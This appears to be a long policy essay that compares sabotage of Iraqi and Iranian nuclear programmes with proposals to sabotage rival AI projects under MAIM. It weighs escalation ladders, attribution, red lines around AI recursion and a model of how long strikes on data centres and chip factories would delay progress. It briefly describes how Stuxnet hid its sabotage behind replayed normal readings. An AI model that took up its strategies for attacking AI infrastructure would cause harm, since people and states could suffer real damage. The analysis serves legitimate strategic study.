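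*Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), by Hal Brands and David Palkki, gives grounds for a more favourable view of the strike. It draws on records that American forces captured in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, in which Saddam talks of wanting nuclear weapons so that Arab armies could fight a conventional war against Israel without fear of its nuclear arsenal. He had expressed this ambition before the 1981 attack. If he was always going to seek a bomb, the attack removed one way of getting it without creating the desire for it. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

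The two sides disagree about how much an attack makes the victim work harder. Suppose a programme is four years from success and an attack destroys one year's work, so that it needs five more years at its old pace. If the victim then works 25 percent faster, it finishes in four years (5 / 1.25), and the attack has caused no delay. If it works twice as fast, it finishes in two and a half years. The strike on Osirak therefore delayed Iraq's programme only if Iraq would have worked nearly as hard without it.

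Braut-Hegghammer has strong evidence that the effort grew after the attack, but nobody can know how fast the old programme would have moved without it. There is less room for dispute about coercion, because Saddam did not stop seeking the bomb in either account. He responded to Begin's threat by hiding the work better.

### Stuxnet and the sabotage at Natanz

Iran's nuclear programme has depended mainly on centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need about 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90. The table lists the main attacks before 2026. Its delay figures are estimates by officials and outside experts, and they do not all measure the same thing.

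| Attack | Damage | Estimated delay | Iran's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Almost none to two years | Replaced them and kept expanding |
| Natanz, April 2021 | Power supply and an unknown number of centrifuges | At least nine months for production at the plant | Began enriching to 60 percent |
| Israeli and US strikes, June 2025 | Three enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged | A few months to two years | Kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |

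Stuxnet attacked the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges at Natanz. The plant's control network was not connected to the internet, so somebody probably carried the malware in on a portable drive. It changed the centrifuges' speed for short periods, weeks apart, and the strain eventually broke some of them. It also played back recordings of normal readings so the operators would see nothing wrong.

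David Sanger reported in the New York Times in 2012 that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet and wanted Iranian engineers to blame the centrifuge failures on bad parts or their own incompetence. Disguising sabotage this way is a sensible way to cause delay, but it cannot coerce anyone. The failures were also hard to distinguish from ordinary wear. Iran had nearly 9,000 centrifuges installed and might have replaced up to a tenth of them in a normal year, about as many as Stuxnet is thought to have destroyed.

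Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, and its existence became a kind of message. That November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in some centrifuges. Iran kept enriching uranium and built up its own hacking forces. American officials blamed Iranian hackers for later attacks on US banks and suspected them of wiping some 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco.

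American officials estimated that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka challenged this in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), using inspectors' data. The number of working centrifuges fell in the second half of 2009, but production of enriched uranium soon grew again. She argued that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses its engineers could fix. The production figures cannot settle the disagreement, because the officials were comparing Iran's progress with how fast they thought it would have gone without the attack.

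Supporters of the sabotage also say it gave diplomats time to reach the 2015 nuclear agreement. That may be true, but the agreement also gave Iran relief from economic sanctions and let it keep some enrichment. Iran removed about 13,000 centrifuges under the agreement, roughly thirteen times as many as Stuxnet had broken. The United States left in 2018, and Iran then began to exceed the agreement's limits.

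On 11 April 2021, days after talks on restoring the 2015 nuclear agreement had begun in Vienna, an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel, which did not officially confirm a role. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet, and it started that week. Enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

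Iran also wanted bargaining power in Vienna, and might have raised its enrichment level eventually without the explosion. But its officials publicly presented the increase as a response to the sabotage. The damaged plant produced less for a time, while the programme as a whole moved closer to a bomb. Some observers suspected that the attack was meant to disrupt the talks, not to persuade Tehran. If so, Iran's defiance did not necessarily mean the attack had failed.

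### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States joined on 22 June, using its largest bunker-destroying bombs. Donald Trump then told Iran that it "must now make peace" and warned that there were many targets left. Like a limited nuclear option, this combined a strike, a demand and a threat of further strikes. Israel put more emphasis on destroying the programme, and the strikes served that aim too, because damaged plants cannot enrich uranium whatever Iran's government decides.

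The fighting stopped after 12 days, soon after Iran fired missiles at the American base in Qatar. Iran did not agree to give up enrichment, so this exchange, like the one in 2024, ended without a concession.

Trump said the US strikes in June 2025 had "obliterated" the Iranian nuclear sites they hit. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. Part of the disagreement is about what was delayed. Rebuilding the plants could take years, but making a bomb from uranium that had survived the bombing might need only a small hidden site.

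The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that just before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who think the surviving stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further.

The attack also deprived the outside world of information. Iran had told the agency on 12 June about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

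### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports that Trump said he had started the war partly to prevent Iran from ever getting a nuclear weapon. A second large campaign within nine months suggests that the first achieved no lasting result through either destruction or persuasion.

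Iran struck back at targets in Gulf states, including data centres, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil, by attacking ships. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April, and Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum on 17 June. Its terms appear in the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). The two governments agreed to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under international supervision. They left the future of enrichment to later talks, limited to 60 days unless both sides agreed to extend them.

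The best evidence in the campaign that force won a concession is that Iran accepted in principle, after more than five weeks of bombing, that it would dilute its most valuable nuclear material. But the United States promised to end all its sanctions, and the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) called the immediate permission for Iran to sell oil freely a major concession from Washington. Analysts cited in *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (Hussain, 2026) saw the familiar exchange of nuclear limits for sanctions relief. Iran had also gained something new to trade by closing the strait. The war may have hastened a bargain, but the terms do not suggest that Iran simply gave in.

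Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said he had permitted the memorandum despite holding a "different view", and that future talks would not mean accepting the enemy's position. Schelling warned that compliance is humiliating, and Khamenei seems to have been trying to make a deal without appearing to comply.

The ceasefire broke down within two weeks. Washington blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated, though negotiators still met in Doha to discuss carrying out the memorandum. The US began a new series of strikes on 7 July. *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that each government accused the other of breaking the agreement first. By then the US military said it was bombing to reduce Iran's ability to attack shipping. Washington also wanted a public statement that the strait was open, so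 Iran faced a new demand before the two sides had carried out the original agreement.

The memorandum expired on 17 August. MercoPress's *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reports that the planned peace talks never took place, so the earlier meetings seem to have covered only how to implement the memorandum.

In July, American intelligence analysts judged that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026), which drew on a Washington Post report. By September, they thought Tehran believed it better understood its own strengths and the limits of American pressure, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026). Iran had learned from repeated strikes what it could survive. The war was also draining US military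 stocks and political support, as Ben Ari (2026) reports in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*.

Defenders of the attacks can answer that Iran's known enrichment plants are in ruins and that it has no bomb. They have a good case that the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program. Iran could enrich uranium at three known plants in early June 2025, and there is no public evidence that it has restored any of them. How long the delay lasts depends on the missing uranium and on whether Iran has a working plant that nobody has found. Al-Monitor suggests that Iran's case for building a weapon may meanwhile have grown stronger, which would repeat the pattern Braut-Hegghammer found in Iraq.

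In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) back into the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Earlier that month Iran had told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). Iran also worried that others might misuse information about its programme. Washington was offering rewards of up to $20 million for such information.

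Iran's stated fear is reasonable, because an inspection that located its uranium could also give an attacker the location, though Iran may be using the threats as an excuse to hide the material. Washington would have to convince Iran that revealing the uranium was safer than hiding it, but Israel began bombing in 2025 on the day inspectors were due at Isfahan.

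## The case for and against escalating sabotage of a rival AI project

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, liken the sabotage of a rival's AI project to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation where Adam Khoja also works. The paper defends MAIM, which Hendrycks had proposed six months earlier with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The comparison with Iran suggests a more limited effect than the better-known comparison with nuclear deterrence, since the attacks on Iran delayed its programme without persuading its leaders to abandon it.

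### The proposal and its ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast that major powers would threaten to sabotage any project likely to give a rival sole control of superintelligence, because they could not trust the rival's promises about how it would use that control. They thought states could already carry out such threats. Frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat, most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

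The recommendation was to make this standoff more predictable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panicked, and eventually they would let each other inspect the projects.

The main red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and build their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja choose it because a small lead could very quickly become decisive, and because humans would have little oversight of what the systems were building.

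A government that saw a rival approaching this line would start with mild measures and move to harsher ones. The table outlines the steps and what the target's government would probably see.

| Step | What the attacker does | What the target sees |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watches the project | Usually nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Disrupts the work and hides its role | A malfunction |
| Overt cyberattack | Disables computers without disguising the attack | An attack, with a likely suspect |
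| Physical strikes | Destroys data centres or their power supply | An attack by a known state |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks things unrelated to AI | The start of a war |

If a rival seems determined to build superintelligence at any cost, Hendrycks and Khoja advise other states to "apply escalating interventions to communicate rising discomfort with the rival's activity", and to show that they are willing to go further. A limited nuclear strike relies on the same reasoning, because in both cases the early attack matters mostly as a signal of later ones. Sabotage used this way must therefore meet the same five requirements: a known sender, a clear demand, a believable reserve, a believable promise to stop, and a target able to comply.

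An attacker also has a practical reason to start with mild sabotage. It cannot be sure which methods will work, so it may try mild ones first to find out whether it needs harsher ones. The target then cannot easily tell whether a second attack is a sterner warning or another attempt after the first one failed.

### A message that looks like a malfunction

Large computer systems break down without any help from an enemy. Suppose American officials think there is a 0.2 probability that somebody is sabotaging a training run. They expect a sabotaged run to fail with probability 0.6 and an untouched one with probability 0.3. The run fails, and Bayes' rule gives the new probability of sabotage:

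0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.33.

The officials still think an ordinary fault is twice as likely as sabotage. If they also think there is a 60 percent chance that any saboteur is China, the probability that China attacked them is only 20 percent. That is too low for most governments to treat the failure as a message from Beijing.

A second failure would raise the probability of sabotage to 0.5 and a third to 0.67, as long as each failure is separate evidence. Three failures caused by one bad batch of chips would not count as separate evidence. The attacker would also have to carry out three attacks before the target concluded that someone was probably sabotaging it.

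Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can deter a project whether or not anyone can trace the attack. They also say that if other communication fails, early escalations "themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". Both claims can be true, but they describe different ways of influencing a rival. The first is deterrence by denial, in which a government may decide not to attempt a recursion because it expects somebody to wreck it, even if it doesn't know who. For sabotage to work as a message, the rival government has to know at least that the failure was an attack and what provoked it. If it is thinking of giving in, it also has to know who can call off the next attack.

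A saboteur could make its message clear by warning in advance that it will disrupt any attempt at recursive self-improvement, or by privately admitting responsibility afterwards. But an admission gives the target someone to retaliate against, and evidence to support it would help the target's engineers find how the attacker got in. A clearer message therefore leaves the saboteur with less of the deniability that made covert sabotage seem safe.

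In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise several problems, including attribution. They argue that advanced AI could imitate the methods of another country's hackers, making it harder to know whom to punish. A reader defending MAIM commented on the article that they had confused attacks by AI with attacks on AI projects, and that everyone would know who had fired a missile at a data centre. That is a good answer for the upper steps of the escalation ladder, but it doesn't help with covert sabotage, where the escalation is supposed to begin.

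### Can anyone see the red line?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), written by David Abecassis and published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed critique of the proposed red line. Abecassis argues that MAIM requires states to act on a line they cannot see until it may be too late. He does not oppose coercion in principle, and MIRI has long warned about superintelligence. He begins with a 2023 article by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted an international ban on frontier AI development and said participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

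AI speeds up AI research gradually, so there may be no single day on which recursive self-improvement begins. A company can train a model to program better, without intending to automate research, and find that it is also better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they often find ways to get more out of a model after training it. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge from a distance how close a project is to recursive self-improvement, when even its developers do not know.

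A government can exploit this by approaching the line in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this salami slicing. It has no close equivalent in a nuclear attack, because a missile launch can't be divided into small steps.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to intervene. If those projections prove too optimistic, they say, inspections could help states enforce an earlier red line. Abecassis had already objected that this reasoning is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but a state cannot make a credible threat about something it can only detect through inspections.

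Espionage could break the circle for a while. A state could base its first demand on what its spies find, then ask for inspections to learn what they could not. But this depends on AI companies remaining easy to spy on, and each demand that reveals what a rival knows gives the companies a reason to improve their security.

The other reply is that red lines do not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a cyberattack that did enough damage to its critical infrastructure. They have not said exactly how much damage, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, gives a similar example. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down,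 but the possibility of a shootdown still discourages Russia from going too far.

These examples show that vague threats can deter, although rivals may have had other reasons for leaving the grid alone. Compellence is different because the target is already doing something and must know what to stop. A demand for "no recursion" might mean that humans must approve each experiment, or that AI may not design new models at all. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that ambiguity has limits. They say a threat triggered by a term as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not work, and they want governments to keep clarifying their positions through talks.

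Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Factories and data centres are easier to watch than research, so the demand would be clearer. It would also be far larger, since a country would have to give up advanced AI it might have used safely.

### False alarms

Counting chips may not be enough to track a rival's progress either. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that better algorithms could matter as much as chips, data centres and computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing R1, a model developed at much lower cost than leading American ones. Progress could also come in spurts too fast for spies to report, and it could happen at many separate laboratories. Governments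 might spread false information to hide their progress.

Arnold worries that American agencies might miss a new method that gives China a decisive lead. They might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, and recommend sabotage.

The second error could be common. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rival has a 10 percent chance of crossing the red line in any year. An intelligence agency detects 80 percent of crossings, but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. Over a hundred years, it would on average detect eight of ten crossings and raise nine false alarms in the other 90 years. A government that responded to every alarm with sabotage would therefore attack a rival that had not crossed the line slightly more often than one that had.

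Fear of attack adds to the danger, because a state that expects its rival to mistake its intentions may attack first, and the rival knows this. Spying might reduce the uncertainty, but a spy who can measure a project's progress may also be able to steal its methods. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counted stealing a model's weights as arguably a form of sabotage, since the theft narrows the leader's advantage. By that standard, even spying, the lowest step on the escalation ladder, is a hostile act.

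Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened governments would sabotage each other anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder would at least make them start small. If they are right, MAIM reduces a danger that would exist without it. But if governments would otherwise do nothing, or only complain, a doctrine of sabotage would lead them to attack over false alarms.

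Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments currently regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change with strategic conditions, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but the doctrine came to seem normal only after the bombing of two cities and the construction of large arsenals.

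### What the attacker holds back, and what the target can threaten

Cyber access is a weak reserve force because an attack that uses it can reveal it. Abecassis adds that a company might notice a sabotaged training run early and restore a version of the model saved before the damage. If malware began destroying hardware, engineers could switch off the power before it spread. A company that recovers this way has less reason to fear a repeat of the attack.

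An attacker can still threaten missile strikes after a hacking operation has failed. Early sabotage is therefore frightening mostly because a physical attack might follow, so the target has to believe that the attacker would risk one.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is useful even if the target spends heavily on protection. Defences would take money and effort away from research, and a rival that built them while refusing to negotiate would confirm its "belligerent intentions". The first point is sound, but it only supports using the threat to delay a rival. The second is doubtful because any government whose project had been sabotaged would want to protect it, whether it planned to dominate the world or only to run its data centres in peace. Better protection would also remove the attacker's milder options, leaving it to choose between physical force and giving up.

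The target can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with MAIM. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader considering an attack on American data centres would have to weigh losing the AI race against the risk of nuclear war, and might well prefer to lose the race.

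Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American warning to show that a vague red line can deter. But that warning is a red line against sabotage, so it counts against their argument here. If it has protected the power grid from foreign hackers, it might protect data centres too.

Wildeford and Delaney write that a government that rejected MAIM could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its projects and conceal how far they had advanced. They call this strategy risky but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed red lines. The MAIM defender who replied to them called such a retaliation threat plausible "though destabilizing".

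Delaney later broke the forecast into three parts, assuming that the United States is ahead. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he put the chance at 60 percent that China would sabotage American AI seriously enough to delay it by at least six months. If China did, he gave a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that coercion by sabotage would work, though the estimates are one analyst's judgement.

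### What the target gains by stopping

Within weeks of the original proposal, three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), responded in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the analysts warned that states might attack too early on poor intelligence, and called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. A state that sincerely wanted superintelligence only for protection would not accept that description, so each government could see itself as the defender.

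Rehman and colleagues also question whether the target has any reason to comply, since a government that halts its project loses what a successful attack would destroy. Suppose finishing the project is worth 100 to the target and will cost another 10. If the target halts, it gets nothing. If it continues and has an 80 percent chance of losing the project to sabotage, its expected gain is still 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. It should continue unless sabotage has more than a 90 percent chance of success.

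Demanding that the target stop only the recursion would change this calculation. Suppose the target's other AI work is worth 40, and that successful sabotage would destroy this too. Continuing is now worth 0.2 × 140 − 10 = 18, while stopping is worth 40. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend something like this when they suggest tying threats to especially dangerous methods, so that a rival moves to safer ones. But if the target sees only a 40 percent chance that the attacks will end after it complies, stopping is worth 16, and it should continue.

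Such a bargain therefore requires the attacker to distinguish a recursion from ordinary AI work and to leave the ordinary work alone. Abecassis doubts that anyone can separate the two so neatly. Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that the threat is worthwhile even if the rival refuses to stop, because it slows the rival down and exposes its intentions. Here they are defending sabotage as a way to delay the rival and gain information, and no longer as a way to win a concession.

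The target also has to prove that it has stopped. In the earlier German example, satellites could photograph Soviet divisions that had halted. A data centre looks the same from above whether its computers are designing a new AI system or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. These methods might work for the largest sites, but they are still at an early stage of development. As in Iran, the target might also fear that an attacker would use an inspector's report to decide where to aim.

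A promise to end the sabotage may not be enough, because the target will also worry about the attacker's own AI project. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself. He thinks China might accept limits on its own work in exchange for an American slowdown, since a government worried enough to commit sabotage would probably also value a joint pause. The attacker would then have to guarantee limits on its research for years, which is much harder than guaranteeing a ceasefire.

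The leading state could try to prevent the crisis by reassuring its rival before anyone attacks. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a 2026 paper, discusses how it might do this. Delaney suggests that the United States could write a rule into its AI systems that forbids them to help overthrow a foreign government or build a successor system without the same rule. He doubts that this would fully reassure Beijing, because a country that became dominant would no longer face the pressures that normally make governments keep their promises.

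Domestic politics may prevent even a sensible bargain. In the United States, private companies make many of the important AI decisions, so the government would have to order them to stop. The government's opponents could call that giving in to Chinese blackmail. Delaney notes that a president might avoid some of the humiliation by saying that the country was slowing down because of its own safety concerns.

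Two of the three RAND critics have also proposed ways to achieve stability without threatening sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, proposes making the AI industry better able to withstand shocks, so that rivals gain less by attacking it. MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, so a country cannot fully adopt both approaches.

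### The CNAS report and Chinese reactions

Most of this debate assumes that China would be sabotaging an American project. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considered the reverse in *Superpowers and AGI*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the report on 27 August 2026. Stokes defines AGI as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. He asks what would happen if it were imminent or already existed, without predicting when it will arrive.

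Stokes recommends a scenario exercise for officials to explore when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from building AGI. He also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China about AI. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), reports that his possible measures range from diplomacy and spying to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, including strikes before China has developed AGI. At an online event in early September, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence would justify such action.

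Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". This fits the survey evidence on how Americans react to cyberattacks. Stokes was more worried about physical strikes and acknowledged that they could lead to general war.

His report also weakens the case for attacking early. CNAS says that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable. AGI is also less central to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley. An American president who accepted these points and still attacked early would be risking war to prevent an uncertain gain that China might not be seeking.

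Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, responded on 5 September. According to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒, he said China should treat any attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He also called for a stronger nuclear arsenal, which he described as China's final card in a military confrontation, and said his purpose was to deter an attack.

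观察者网 was less warlike, saying that competition over technology was no reason for war. It noted that a think tank's report is not American policy, but complained that openly discussing such strikes would damage relations. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, took the proposal as a sign that the Americans were rattled, according to 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026).

None of these commentators speaks for the Chinese government, and what people say about a hypothetical attack may differ from what leaders would do after a real one. Still, Hu answered a suggestion of sabotage with a threat of retaliation, as Wildeford and Delaney had expected a target to do. Peng's reaction illustrates another danger, that the other side may see threats meant to show resolve as evidence of fear.

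### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. Everyone could recognise an attack as crossing a red line, see it coming and identify the attacker. The victim's weapons would survive and succeed in punishing the attacker. Nuclear weapons could not easily escape human control, and both sides understood all of this. They think MAIM lacks a recognisable red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and that the other three conditions are in doubt.

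Hendrycks and Khoja object that this is the wrong test, because assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. They say the comparison was meant to help explain the idea, and that the argument depends on the particular features of AI. This answers several of the seven points, since a saboteur doesn't need a reserve that can survive a nuclear attack. But attribution and shared understanding matter again if the sabotage is meant to send a message.

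A limited nuclear strike is a closer comparison because it is also a small attack meant to send a message, but its message would be much easier to understand. Soviet leaders would have known that the United States had attacked them, that thousands of American weapons remained, and that their army had to halt. A company whose training run failed might not know that it had been attacked, who did it, whether more attacks could follow, or what it was supposed to stop doing. The one advantage of sabotage is that it can delay the project even if nobody gets the message, whereas destroying three airfields would not have stopped the Soviet army.

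The vulnerability may not be mutual either. A country with little advanced AI has little to lose from retaliatory sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models, and Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack. To deter Russia, the United States would have to threaten something other than Russian AI.

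Near the top of the escalation ladder, sabotage either uses nuclear weapons or risks nuclear war. Delaney extends the list of possible attacks to nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and then to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics over a wide area. Even a conventional missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would put pressure on the other government partly through what Schelling called brinkmanship, because both countries have nuclear weapons and neither could be sure the fighting would stop short of nuclear war.

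Beliefs about superintelligence could make that risk unusually hard to contain. Under the earlier formula for brinkmanship, a government should accept at most a 1 percent risk of general war if war would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good. But a government that expected to lose its independence to a rival's superintelligence might consider stopping it half as good as a general war would be bad, which would raise the limit to 33 percent. If both governments thought this way, each could rationally keep escalating until the chance of war reached one in three.

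## Estimates, exercises and real attacks on data centres

The argument over MAIM has mostly been about whether a government would dare to attack a rival's data centres, and less about how much time the attack would gain. That delay affects the threat's value as a signal, because a rival that can soon replace what it loses has less reason to give in.

### How long a delay could strikes cause?

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how far physical attacks could set back American or Chinese progress toward superintelligence. It measures progress by effective compute, which combines the calculating power of a country's AI chips with the quality of its algorithms. Halving the number of calculations an algorithm needs for the same result counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

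The modeller forecast how many chips each country would have, how they would be spread among data centres, and how quickly research would improve the algorithms. China's share of the world's compute fell from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the attack, as China lost ways to obtain foreign chips. A simulated attack then destroyed some of the chips. The delay is the extra time the attacked country needs to reach the effective compute needed for superintelligence, or for an earlier milestone.

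| Attack | What it destroys | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data centres | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute | Very short |
| Chip factories | The few plants that make and package advanced chips | Up to almost ten times longer, if the attack comes early |
| Both | Existing compute and most new supply | Not much longer at its peak, but less dependent on an early attack |
| Both, with repeated strikes | 90 percent of compute at first, then 90 percent of new compute each month | Longest |

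The delays range from roughly one to five years overall. No attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. Even these delays would require strikes on several dozen targets, and a single site might have separate buildings and power connections to destroy.

Destroying most of a country's chips achieves little because the country is adding new ones so fast. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and is tripling its stock every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but new chips keep arriving on schedule. After one year the country has 210 units instead of 300, and after two years 810 instead of 900. It reaches 300 only about three months late. Its researchers can run fewer experiments in the meantime, which adds to the delay, but they keep every algorithm they had already invented.

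Attacking the factories avoids this problem by cutting off the supply of new chips. But the most important factories for American AI are TSMC's in Taiwan, so China would have to attack Taiwan to slow down the United States. Attacking factories also works best years before anyone has built a dangerous system, because by the time a government has strong evidence of danger, its rival has already installed most of the chips it needs.

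The target country can also pool its surviving compute. In the model, its government gives 90 percent of that compute to the leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of attacking both data centres and factories. Suppose the leading company has 25 of a country's 100 units of compute and uses 15 of them for research. If an attack destroys 80 units and the government gives the company 18 of the remaining 20, the company has three more units for research than it had before the attack.

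### The assumptions that matter most

The modeller assumed that the target would keep building data centres at the planned rate, whatever it cost. Private investors and insurers might refuse to fund or insure buildings that an enemy was bombing. A government could take over the funding, but if it hesitated, the delay would be longer than the modeller estimated.

Pooling may also be harder than the modeller assumed. In the model, the government hands over the chips in the same month as the attack, while the country is still under threat and other companies are losing their computers. Combining chips scattered among many owners into one working system would probably take longer.

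The model also assumes that AI systems speed up the search for better algorithms as they improve. This shortens the delay because the target needs fewer chips to finish. If AI speeds up research less than expected, lost chips will be harder to make up for. On the other hand, the attacks in the model hit their intended targets, while a real attacker would miss some or fail to find them.

The estimate is therefore rough, and an attack could cause a longer delay than the model predicts. It also covers only the destruction of compute, not hacking, sanctions or the loss of key researchers. The finding that a few strikes gain little time depends mainly on how fast countries are adding chips, so it seems more reliable than the range of one to five years.

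### A warning that costs the target little

A small attack could still work as a signal if it made the target fear a larger one. But the model also implies a limit on how much the target should fear the larger attack. Suppose Beijing demands that Washington halt its project for five years, and Washington expects a full campaign of strikes to delay the project by three. If Washington cares only about time, it should refuse the demand and accept the strikes.

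The deaths, the economic damage and the danger of nuclear war could also persuade Washington to stop. But the attacker would then be relying on ordinary punishment and brinkmanship, and the special vulnerability of data centres would add much less to the threat.

According to the model, destroying a handful of data centres cannot delay superintelligence for several years, so a government that wants such a delay has to attack on a scale that no longer looks limited. The modeller recognises that a small strike might be attractive if it could achieve the delay, because China could present it as a limited action and offer talks, and the United States would find it harder to justify an all-out response.

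A small strike could help the project it was aimed at. In the modeller's example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan frightens Washington into pooling its chips, which leaves the leading American company with more compute than it would have had without the blockade. An attacked government would probably also move its AI work into protected sites under military control and concentrate on military uses, making the project more dangerous to the attacker.

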